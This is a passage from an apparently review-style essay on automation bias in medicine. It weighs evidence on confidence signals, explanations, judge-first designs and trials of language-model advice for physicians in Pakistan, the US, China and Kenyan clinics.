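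Suppose a system is right in 70 of 100 cases and its user, working alone, in 60. Without more information, the user should follow the system every time and will get 70 right. Now suppose the system reports high confidence in 50 cases and is right in 45 of them, and reports low confidence in the other 50 and is right in 25. A user who follows it only when its confidence is high will get 45 of the first 50 right and, at 60% accuracy, 30 of the rest, or 75 in total. To gain those five cases, the user has to ignore some correct advice in the low-confidence cases. The gain depends on the system's confidence estimates being accurate and on the user knowing roughly how good their own judgment is.

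McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested the idea with another icing aid. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw continual updates of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response did not work.

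The reversals matter because a pilot who has acted on wrong advice can still recover if the aircraft's behaviour raises doubts soon enough, and a low confidence figure may prompt those doubts. Fewer stalls could also result from pilots accepting less wrong advice or more correct advice. The pilots' better estimates of the aid's accuracy suggest that they had become better at telling correct advice from wrong, not just more sceptical.

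Later results were less encouraging. Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, studied a decision aid for choosing a Medicare prescription drug plan and tested several ways of displaying its confidence, including a face whose expression changed. None of them affected trust or performance compared with showing no confidence information, so the displays did not measurably reduce how often people followed wrong advice or increase how often they followed correct advice.

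Price argues that comparing plans left people no attention for another number. But a pilot landing an iced aircraft is busy too, so this explanation is incomplete. The pilots may have gained more because they could quickly try a different response and feel the result, whereas someone who doubted a recommended plan had to return to the long and difficult task of comparing its features with those of the others.

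*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* also describes mixed findings. In one study, people who saw that a system's input was very uncertain had less confidence and trust in it. In another, showing the system's confidence as a percentage had little effect on people who already knew its measured accuracy. Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave 160 students feedback meant to correct their trust in a system that recommended plans for uncrewed vehicles, but according to Romeo and Conti, the feedback did not help them recognise wrong advice. Confidence displays are promising for tasks like the pilots', but a hospital should test its system with and without one before assuming that doctors will use the display. Whether language models can provide usable confidence signals is a separate question.

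### Explanations

Many designers expect explanations to reduce overreliance. They reason that if a program gives reasons for its advice, users will notice when the reasons are bad and reject the advice. This assumes that users examine the reasons, that wrong advice comes with visibly bad reasons, that users know enough to recognize them, and that examining the reasons takes less effort than working out the answer.

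The evidence that explanations protect users from bad advice is weak. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with advice from an AI model, some of it systematically biased. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), the biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. This should have been a favourable test for explanations, since users can learn to spot systematic errors.

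One reason may be that users treat an explanation as a pointer to the answer instead of examining it as evidence. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. Some also saw heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image influenced the system most. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right, and tended to encourage overdiagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably focused on the coloured areas and neglected the rest of the image. If so, an explanation could also cause omission errors. However, the overall differences between the groups were not significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence that heatmaps fail to protect radiologists than that they harm them.

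Explanations can also increase trust whether or not the system deserves it. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), students who learned why a visual detection aid might make mistakes trusted it more and were more likely to rely on it. They relied on an aid that performed worse than they did just as readily as on one that performed better. Goddard's review cites the study as evidence that explaining a system's reasoning reduces automation bias, but its table of results describes a potential for misuse. Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) found that physicians agreed with diagnoses more often when shown explanations written by a language model, although the explanations contained errors.

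Changing the length or type of explanation has not solved the problem in several studies that Romeo and Conti describe. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) compared four types of explanation with 41 people screening chemotherapy prescriptions, and none significantly improved their ability to detect wrong advice. In a hiring task with 1,403 participants, Cecil and colleagues (2024) found that complex explanations increased mental load and did not reduce the harm from wrong advice. But when Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 psychiatrists to choose antidepressants, very simple explanations misled them the most when the advice was wrong.

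These studies suggest that explanations tend to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. This can still improve average performance if the system is usually right, but so can anything else that persuades people to follow it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, so explanations will reduce overreliance only if they make checking easier. They tested this with 731 people who solved mazes with an AI system's help. According to Romeo and Conti, explanations had little effect when the maze and the explanation were both hard or both easy, but they helped when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use.

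An explanation that makes advice easy to check can, in principle, reduce acceptance of wrong advice without reducing acceptance of correct advice. For example, finding a way through a large maze takes a long time, but anyone can trace a suggested route and see whether it crosses a wall. If the explanation draws the route, people can easily detect a wrong answer or confirm a correct one.

Few explanations of medical advice make the advice this easy to check. A heatmap shows a radiologist where to look, but the radiologist still has to judge whether the shadow there is a cancer, which is the difficult part. A drug alert that displays the patient's recorded allergy is closer to the maze, because the doctor can compare the record with the order in a few seconds. The reply by Vasconcelos and colleagues convincingly explains why most explanations fail, but it applies mainly to tasks in which an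 answer is much easier to check than to find.

Information about the subject may help users more than information about the system's reasoning. Dikmen and Burns (2022) had 40 students assess loans with an AI system and gave some of them knowledge about lending as they worked. Those students relied less on the system's wrong predictions. The experiment was small, but the result makes sense, because people need to know something about a subject to recognise bad reasoning about it.

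### Judgment before advice

A more demanding remedy is to make users form their own opinion before they see the system's. The American rules for computer-aided detection require this for mammograms. A radiologist who follows them reads the image before seeing the system's marks and can only add findings afterwards. Cancers found at the first reading therefore can't be dismissed because the system missed them, but false marks can still lead to unnecessary recalls.

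In a study by Hadjiiski and colleagues (2004), ten readers judged whether breast masses were malignant, first alone and then with the help of software. With the software, each reader recalled on average 1.9 more of the 138 malignant masses and 2.4 more of the 115 benign ones, so forming an opinion first did not stop the software from adding false alarms.

The rules also cannot ensure that the first reading is thorough. A radiologist who expects the software to point out anything suspicious may search less carefully from the start. This may be one reason why, in the comparison by Lehman and colleagues, radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had lower sensitivity with it, despite the rules.

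Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested the general principle with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. They used three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting advice. In the first, participants had to decide before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to request the advice, and in the third, they had to wait for it. Other participants saw the advice at once, with either an explanation or a statement of its uncertainty, and another group had no AI system.

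Romeo and Conti report that the forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with the two simpler designs. When the advice was correct, people performed about equally well with either kind of design. Of the remedies in this section, forcing designs have the clearest evidence that they mainly reduce acceptance of wrong advice.

But participants found the forcing designs more mentally demanding, trusted them less and preferred the simpler ones. Their ratings were negatively correlated with their performance, so a company that chose a design by user preference could easily choose the one that misled users most. The forcing designs also helped people more if they enjoyed demanding mental work. The volunteers were substituting ingredients, a low-stakes task, whereas a doctor who had to wait for advice in every case might find a way around the delay.

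Other experiments confirm that it matters whether people see a system's advice before or after forming their own judgment. When Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a defendant's guilt with an AI system's help, those who saw its assessment first were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared the two orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI output first improved diagnostic accuracy but also made doctors more susceptible to its errors.

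In Cabitza's experiment, doctors who judged first sometimes clung to their opinion when the system disagreed, and could become too trusting of the system after it agreed. Clinging to a first answer was also a risk in Berner's study, where residents corrected only 20 of the 121 lists that were wrong at first, though QMR often failed to display the right diagnosis prominently. Outside Buçinca's experiment, judging first may therefore make people less likely to accept correct advice as well as wrong advice. It also does little to help when the user and the system make the same mistake, because their agreement gives the user no reason to look again.

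Early advice can also be useful because it reaches users before they settle on an answer. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a randomised trial with computer-simulated patients, found that suggesting diagnoses at the start raised general practitioners' accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The same article reports that QMR and Iliad, which doctors consulted after making their own diagnoses, produced a gain of 4.4 points for the 144 qualified doctors in Friedman's study. Because the two figures come from different tasks, they do not show that early advice is better, but they count against a general rule that advice should come last. A list of possibilities at the start may broaden a doctor's thinking, whereas a single recommendation is more likely to narrow it.

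The amount of time people have also matters. In a study of 40 people by Cao and colleagues (2023), those who had longer to look at a problem before seeing the AI suggestion trusted their own judgment more. Those who had less time to decide afterwards stayed closer to the suggestion. A hospital that asks for an independent opinion but allows only a few seconds for it may get little benefit.

A critiquing system avoids some of these drawbacks by showing a message only when its conclusion differs from the user's. In a study whose results Goddard reports, Guerlain and colleagues (1993) tested one with 32 certified blood bank staff, who had to identify antibodies in blood samples by ruling out the alternatives. With the critiquing version, participants ruled out each antibody themselves and saw a brief error message if the program's conclusion differed. With the partly automated version, the program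 could rule out all the antibodies it classed as impossible.

| Share of cases misdiagnosed | Critiquing | Partly automated |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the program could handle | 11.9% | 5.6% |
| Cases beyond its competence | 43% | 76% |

Staff with the critiquing version were much less likely than those with the partly automated version to be misled on cases beyond the program's competence. They made more mistakes on ordinary cases, but that difference was not statistically significant. If both differences are real, the critiquing version would produce fewer total errors when more than about 16% of cases are beyond the program's competence, and the partly automated version would produce fewer when the share is lower.

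A second experiment by Guerlain's team (1995) compared working with a critiquing program to working without computer help. The misdiagnosis rate was 46% without the program and 5% with it, and performance tended to improve even on a case that the program was not fully competent to handle. Critiquing suits this work because the staff solve the problem in steps that a program can follow and comment on. A radiologist's search of an image is much harder to break into such steps.

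### Explanations and active checking in 35 studies

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025, 11 of them in healthcare. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They recommend designs that get users to check the advice.

The first conclusion is well supported, since explanations failed in several studies with different users and tasks. The recommendation has weaker support. It relies heavily on the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues and on the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues, in which people who checked more thoroughly made better choices. Those people chose how much to check, so they may already have been more careful or more capable. Romeo and Conti also acknowledge that a design that demands too much effort in checking can overload users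 and make their decisions worse.

The review has other limits. Of its 19,774 participants, 9,000 came from a single study of aircraft identification. Romeo and Conti excluded conference papers, and they acknowledge that their search terms missed several relevant studies. They also suggest, more as a proposal than a finding, that future systems adapt explanations to each user's expertise and willingness to think hard.

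In one study that Romeo and Conti cover, the system made no recommendation. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) had 16 orthopaedic doctors look for spinal fractures on X-rays. The system showed them similar past cases, including some that contradicted their first assessment, and left the interpretation to them. Romeo and Conti report that this encouraged reflection without replacing the doctors' judgment. Withholding recommendations keeps doctors from following wrong ones, but it also deprives them of correct ones. A misleading choice of past cases could still steer them towards the wrong answer.

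## Whether language models produce the same errors

Each system in the earlier research did one narrow job, such as reading a heart tracing. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, will answer almost any question a doctor types and explain its answer in fluent prose. A confident, well-written answer may seem more reliable than it is, although Sánchez notes that none of the studies in his review tested this directly.

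Language models' answers to the same question also vary. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave seven models the admission records of 158 patients with rare blood diseases and asked each model five times for the ten most likely diagnoses. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.152. A doctor can learn that ECG software tends to mistake extra heartbeats for atrial fibrillation, but it must be harder to learn the weaknesses of a program that gives a different answer each time.

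### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

Qazi and colleagues describe the best-known trial of overreliance on a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025, recruiting 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

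Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Under the marking scheme in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

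| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the difference on the three that contained errors. If the cases were equally hard and the two groups did equally well on the other three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The difference was therefore probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

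However, the trial had no group that worked without GPT-4o. The comparison group received correct advice, so the gap between the groups combines the harm from wrong advice with the missed benefit of correct advice. The estimate above puts that gap at about 23 points on the altered cases. Wrong advice caused none of it if physicians would have scored 62% on those cases without advice, and all of it if they would have scored 85%.

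The 23-point difference probably reflects both harm and lost benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) used a very similar marking scheme and reported a median score of 74% for American physicians without a language model. If that were also the right baseline for Pakistan, about 12 of the 23 points would be harm and 11 would be lost benefit. The two trials tested different physicians, so this is only a rough guide. Lyell's prescribing experiment had its own baseline because it included a condition with no alerts.

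All 44 physicians had completed the training, so the trial cannot measure how much it helped. It shows only that the training did not fully protect them. The scores also do not show whether physicians accepted the advice without thinking or examined it and found it convincing.

### Bad information from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of bad information and that uniform scepticism towards language models is the wrong response.

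The earlier evidence on human and machine advice supports the first part of this objection. Physicians in Gaube's study followed wrong X-ray diagnoses about as often whether they believed the advice came from AI or from a colleague, and Dutch civil servants treated predictions from algorithms and experts the same way. Those experiments used brief advice, though, and a page of fluent reasoning might have a different effect. Testing this would require giving some physicians the same flawed text under a colleague's name, which Qazi and colleagues did not do.

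But the objection does not make the errors less serious, and physicians can show automation bias towards a system even if they are just as credulous towards colleagues.

The second part of the objection is stronger. On the rough estimate above, correct advice raised a physician's score by about 11 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 12. If a model were right in 90% of cases, physicians who used it as these did would gain almost 9 points on average. Ignoring it would be better only if it were wrong at least about half the time, or if its mistakes were much more dangerous than the mistakes physicians make alone. Physicians therefore need to be more sceptical of the answers that are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of one way to help them do so.

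### Comparisons with unaided doctors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a language model. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers kept GPT-4's own mistakes and did not add any.

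| Form of output | Cases GPT-4 got wrong, out of 20 | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis | Radiologists gave GPT-4's correct diagnosis | Accuracy compared with the unaided group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5 | 25% to 31% | 81% to 90% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 7 | 63% to 80% | 75% to 88% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% | 91% to 94% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

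The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct from cases where it was incorrect. For the list of five, the table counts only the top diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis at least twice as often as those in the other groups. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list makes people less likely to think of other diagnoses, and that step-by-step reasoning helps them spot mistakes. If so, step-by-step reasoning would be an encouraging exception to the earlier finding that explanations rarely protect users from wrong advice.

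The evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. GPT-4 made different numbers of mistakes in the three forms, so the three groups of radiologists did not face the same errors. A radiologist whose wrong diagnosis matched GPT-4's might also have made it without help. The group with step-by-step reasoning also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 cases in that form and in 13 with the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the three forms were equally right or equally wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had an advantage. Radiologists scored 94.0% with it, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% unaided.

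Yu and colleagues also tested whether showing physicians a model's reasoning helps them. They had 28 physicians diagnose five cases each, first alone, then with ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1, and finally with o1's reasoning as well. The suggestions brought less experienced physicians close to the level of specialists, who did not improve significantly. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further benefit.

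When the correct diagnosis was missing from o1's list, the physicians' answers rarely improved. Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists can mislead physicians, but the result is only weak evidence of harm. They counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, and a list without the correct diagnosis was unlikely to help anyone find it.

The familiar mixture of gains and losses is clearer in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), in which 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using an AI chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students in both groups reported being influenced by the chatbot more than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that they had followed the chatbot, but not whether it had helped. The study had no control group,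 like many of the older before-and-after studies.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Many medical products now search a library of documents and attach citations to the language model's answer so that doctors can check it. Chanda and colleagues tested one such system, CORA, with 46 physicians who worked in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer with extracts from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each extract supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

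The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, a better ratio than the two to one in Friedman's study of QMR and Iliad. CORA gave the wrong answer in only 17 of those 23 cases. In the other six, it must have given the same correct answer as the physician, so bad advice evidently doesn't explain the change.

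The physicians' judgment of the citations made a large difference to what they did when they and CORA disagreed.

| | Physician wrong at first, CORA right | Physician right at first, CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judged that at least one citation supported CORA | Switched to the correct answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | Kept the correct answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) |
| Judged that no citation supported CORA | Switched to the correct answer in 17 of 50 cases (34%) | Kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) |

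A citation that seemed to support a wrong answer may have persuaded physicians to give up a correct one. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive and unsupportive citations. Physicians judged whether a citation supported CORA's answer after seeing that answer. Those who already doubted their own answer or were inclined to accept CORA's may have been more likely to see support in the same extract. Some wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others, which would make both the answers and their citations more convincing. The key comparison includes only 48 decisions, although the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

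The physicians had good reason to notice the citations, which were a useful cue on average. In a subset of questions that three physicians had each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. In a minority of cases, the cue failed and relying on it did harm.

The physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting CORA's correct answers than by following its wrong ones, although Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of the latter. They failed to adopt a correct answer from CORA 61 times and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong one 17 times. In the 219 disagreements where one side was right, they ended with 141 correct answers, but would have had 171 if they had always followed CORA. Even when they found no supporting citation, always following CORA would have given them 50 correct answers out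 of 75 instead of 40.

The physicians relied on CORA too little when judged by their policy across all the questions. But like Goddard's doctors, they had no way of knowing how accurate the system was, and the score counts all wrong answers equally.

### Correct advice left unused

One of the first randomised trials had already shown signs of underreliance on language models. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases from the set of 105 used to test QMR and Iliad in 1994. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their normal resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

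Some of the physicians probably saw excellent advice and rejected it, but many may never have received it. The researchers carefully developed the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the physicians had to write their own, and about a quarter of them had used ChatGPT at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in how to write instructions might help. Older diagnostic programs could also fail to show the right diagnosis when users chose the wrong findings to enter, but a chatbot leaves much more to its user. The 92% also comes from just three attempts at six cases.

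*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* describes another trial, with a more favourable result, in which help from a language model significantly improved physicians' decisions about managing patients. Physicians with this help still did no better than the model alone.

A larger study found the same pattern when researchers supplied a purpose-built system. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 Chinese physicians write treatment plans for difficult cases. A score from 0 to 100 measured how fully each plan met a specialist panel's requirements. The physicians averaged 53 alone, 61 with reference material and 66 with the system. The system's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians using it.

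That gap probably overstates underreliance, because a physician may consider a possible complication without writing it down, while the system writes down whatever it was designed to cover. But length does not explain the gap, since the system's plans were shorter than the physicians'.

### Language models in Kenyan clinics

All these experiments used cases on paper, and no patient depended on the answers. The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officers' notes to GPT-4o and returns comments.

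In the first version of Penda's software, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. Penda redesigned the software to run automatically as clinicians typed. It now shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that clinicians can open or ignore, and a red warning that they must acknowledge. During testing, the red warnings appeared too often for gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made them less sensitive.

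NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how the software can help. A clinical officer thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The software showed a yellow alert to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist later diagnosed a congenital heart defect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the new version. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The share of these clinicians' visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so they seem to have learned from the warnings. However, staff of Penda and OpenAI conducted the study, and reviewers judged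 care from written records, which the software also helped to improve. Patients in both groups were about equally likely to say they did not feel better.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the effect on patients by randomly assigning 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial rules out a large effect on short-term treatment failure but not a small one. Reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. Kwan's review of older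 prompts similarly found clear changes in what doctors did but little measurable change in patients' health.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red warnings and the clinicians' responses to them.

| Experts' view of the advice | Warnings | Clinician's response | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
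| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | Not followed | 232 |

The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. At least 634 of these were responses to good advice, even if all 82 responses to neutral or poor advice were also unjustified, and presumably most of the 634 were failures to follow the advice fully. Underreliance was therefore much more common than overreliance with these warnings. But the clinicians acted at least partly on 77% of the warnings, whereas hospital doctors in the studies of drug alerts overrode more than 90%. Clinicians seem to pay more attention to warnings that are usually right and relevant, although the software also forced them to look at the red ones.

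The trial provides much less evidence about overreliance. A review of red warnings cannot detect omission errors, in which GPT-4o overlooks a problem, the screen shows a green tick and the clinician looks no further. In a secondary result, clinicians with AI classified 50% of patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the figure was lower with AI because the software correctly identified some patients as already having diabetes. Omission errors could also explain the difference. So could chance, since the trial examined many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

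In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, when the same clinics used an earlier version of the system. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). Penda's own staff had audited about 100 cases from the early months of that version and found none, although about eight would be expected at that rate. The two teams probably applied different standards of harm. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits that the physicians reviewed, which would have limited both the damage from harmful advice and the benefit from good advice.

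### Omissions in generated notes

Doctors also use language models to write consultation notes and summarise long records. These tools do not recommend anything, but they can still cause errors, because later decisions depend on what the notes and summaries contain. A model may add something false, often called a hallucination, or leave out something important.

The physicians who reviewed the Kenyan records found hallucinations in 3.4% of them, most often wrong expansions of abbreviations or drug names. A reader may notice a drug that makes no sense for the patient, but nothing on the page shows that a summary has left out an allergy. The doctor who saw the patient may remember the allergy, but the next doctor may have only the summary. Finding the omission would require reading the full record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

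Earlier research gives reason to expect that people will not reliably check what language models produce. When the program in Lyell's experiment failed to flag an unsafe medicine, students looked the medicine up in only 15% of scenarios, even though checking took a few clicks. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI-generated content.

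Trials that measure the quality of notes do not show whether doctors miss important facts that a generated note leaves out. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with AI Consult were more likely to produce a comprehensive note, but they wrote the notes themselves and the software pointed out gaps. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a Japanese pilot trial in which notes written with a language model's help were better than notes clinicians wrote alone. Notes can be better on average and still omit an important fact. To measure omission errors, researchers would have to remove important facts from some summaries, give other doctors the complete versions, and compare their decisions. None of the trials described here did this, so the risk is a reasonable inference from research on older systems but has not yet been established for generated notes.

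### Older and newer models

Every model in these trials is weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026. Goh's and Spitzer's participants used versions of GPT-4, and those in Pakistan and Kenya used GPT-4o. Yu's physicians used o1, an early example of a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can install on its own computers.

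Chanda and colleagues also ran CORA without physicians on several other models, which gives some idea of how much the choice of model matters. On dermatology cases published after the models' training, it was right 62.2% of the time with Llama-4 Scout and 80.5% with GPT-5, a 2025 model that newer ones have since surpassed. On examination questions, it was right 93.0% of the time with GPT-5, whereas with Llama-4 Scout it had been right in about 87.5% of the physicians' decisions.

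If the physicians had used the GPT-5 version and behaved the same way, they would have switched from a correct answer to a wrong one about 10 times instead of 17. They would also have rejected slightly more correct advice, because there would have been more of it. As models improve, underreliance will therefore account for a growing share of avoidable errors unless doctors come to trust the models more, in which case they will probably also check the advice less.

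## Which earlier remedies carry over to generative AI

A hospital that adopts a language model has to judge which older remedies are likely to work before researchers can repeat thirty years of experiments with it. The remedies that reduced errors did so by changing something specific, such as how often people looked at a gauge or whether they had their own answer to compare with the system's. A remedy should carry over if that mechanism still operates when the advice comes from a language model. This similarity is a reason to try the remedy, but it does not prove that the remedy will work.

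### What is different about a language model

Older systems usually produced one label or one mark, which the user could accept or reject. A language model may produce a page of text with dozens of separate claims. A doctor can correctly accept the diagnosis in the first line and still miss a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph. A remedy designed for a single decision guards against errors only in the part of the output that contains that decision.

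The text also includes fluent reasons for the answer, whether or not the answer is right. Bokov and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer after the fact and leave out the information that produced it. A doctor who carefully checks such reasoning may be checking something that had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

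Reliability varies with the question and the version of the model. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes tests at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which newer models did better than older ones. But the models were consistently worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one. The researchers had turned off web search and extended reasoning, so the models might do better in ordinary use.

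Even within one task, average accuracy can hide dangerous errors. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses that OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, gave to 60 written cases. The tool's errors in judging urgency were concentrated among the least and most urgent cases, and it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. That rate may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions. Still, a user who knew only the tool's overall accuracy would have trusted it too much in an emergency.

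Finally, a language model may be better at the task than the person using it. Many of the older remedies were meant to make people more sceptical, and in that case the added scepticism could cause more errors than it prevents.

### Accountability and training

Making people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions led them to check a simulated cockpit aid more often. That mechanism doesn't depend on the kind of system, so the remedy should carry over to generative AI, although the original evidence was limited. Checking is now more work, however, since a doctor might need longer to verify a page of advice than to work out the answer alone. Doctors who are accountable but short of time may check only the diagnosis and accept the rest unchecked.

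In the older experiments, omission errors fell most when trainees saw the system fail. This worked because they learned which of the system's functions could fail, one function at a time. A language model has no fixed list of functions. A trainee who has seen it invent a drug dose may become careful about doses and still trust its summary of a patient's record. The lesson may also go out of date when the supplier replaces the model.

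This kind of training should therefore carry over best to products that use a language model for one narrow job, though no trial described here has tested this. If a hospital uses one to write discharge summaries, for example, a trainer could delete an allergy from some practice summaries and then show trainees which deletions they missed.

General warnings and lessons seem less promising. They had modest effects in the cockpit simulations, and AI-literacy training did not fully protect the Pakistani physicians who received flawed advice from GPT-4o.

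### A trial of confidence signals

A warning about a particular answer could help more than a general one. Case-by-case updates on a decision aid's confidence helped pilots judge when to follow its advice on in-flight icing. Such updates matter even more with a language model, because its reliability varies so much from question to question. But the confidence signal must itself be reliable.

Qazi and colleagues, who had run the trial with GPT-4o, tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to diagnose six written cases with or without the signal. Both groups could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each case, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

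Physicians in the treatment group saw two additional pieces of information whenever they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions. The second was a rating of that particular recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light. According to the trial's registration, three models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

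| Light | Average confidence of the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy |
| Orange | Above its usual accuracy but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging, particularly because the signal helped physicians who already had training. The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be large or very small.

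The trial cannot show which part of the signal worked, because the treatment group always saw both. The general accuracy figure may have made physicians more cautious about every recommendation, or the coloured light may have directed their attention to the flawed ones. The distinction matters to a hospital because a general figure is easy to display, whereas the light requires three models to assess every answer. The older research favours the light, since knowing a system's overall accuracy does not help a user to find its errors. To settle this, researchers would need two more groups, each shown only one part of the signal.

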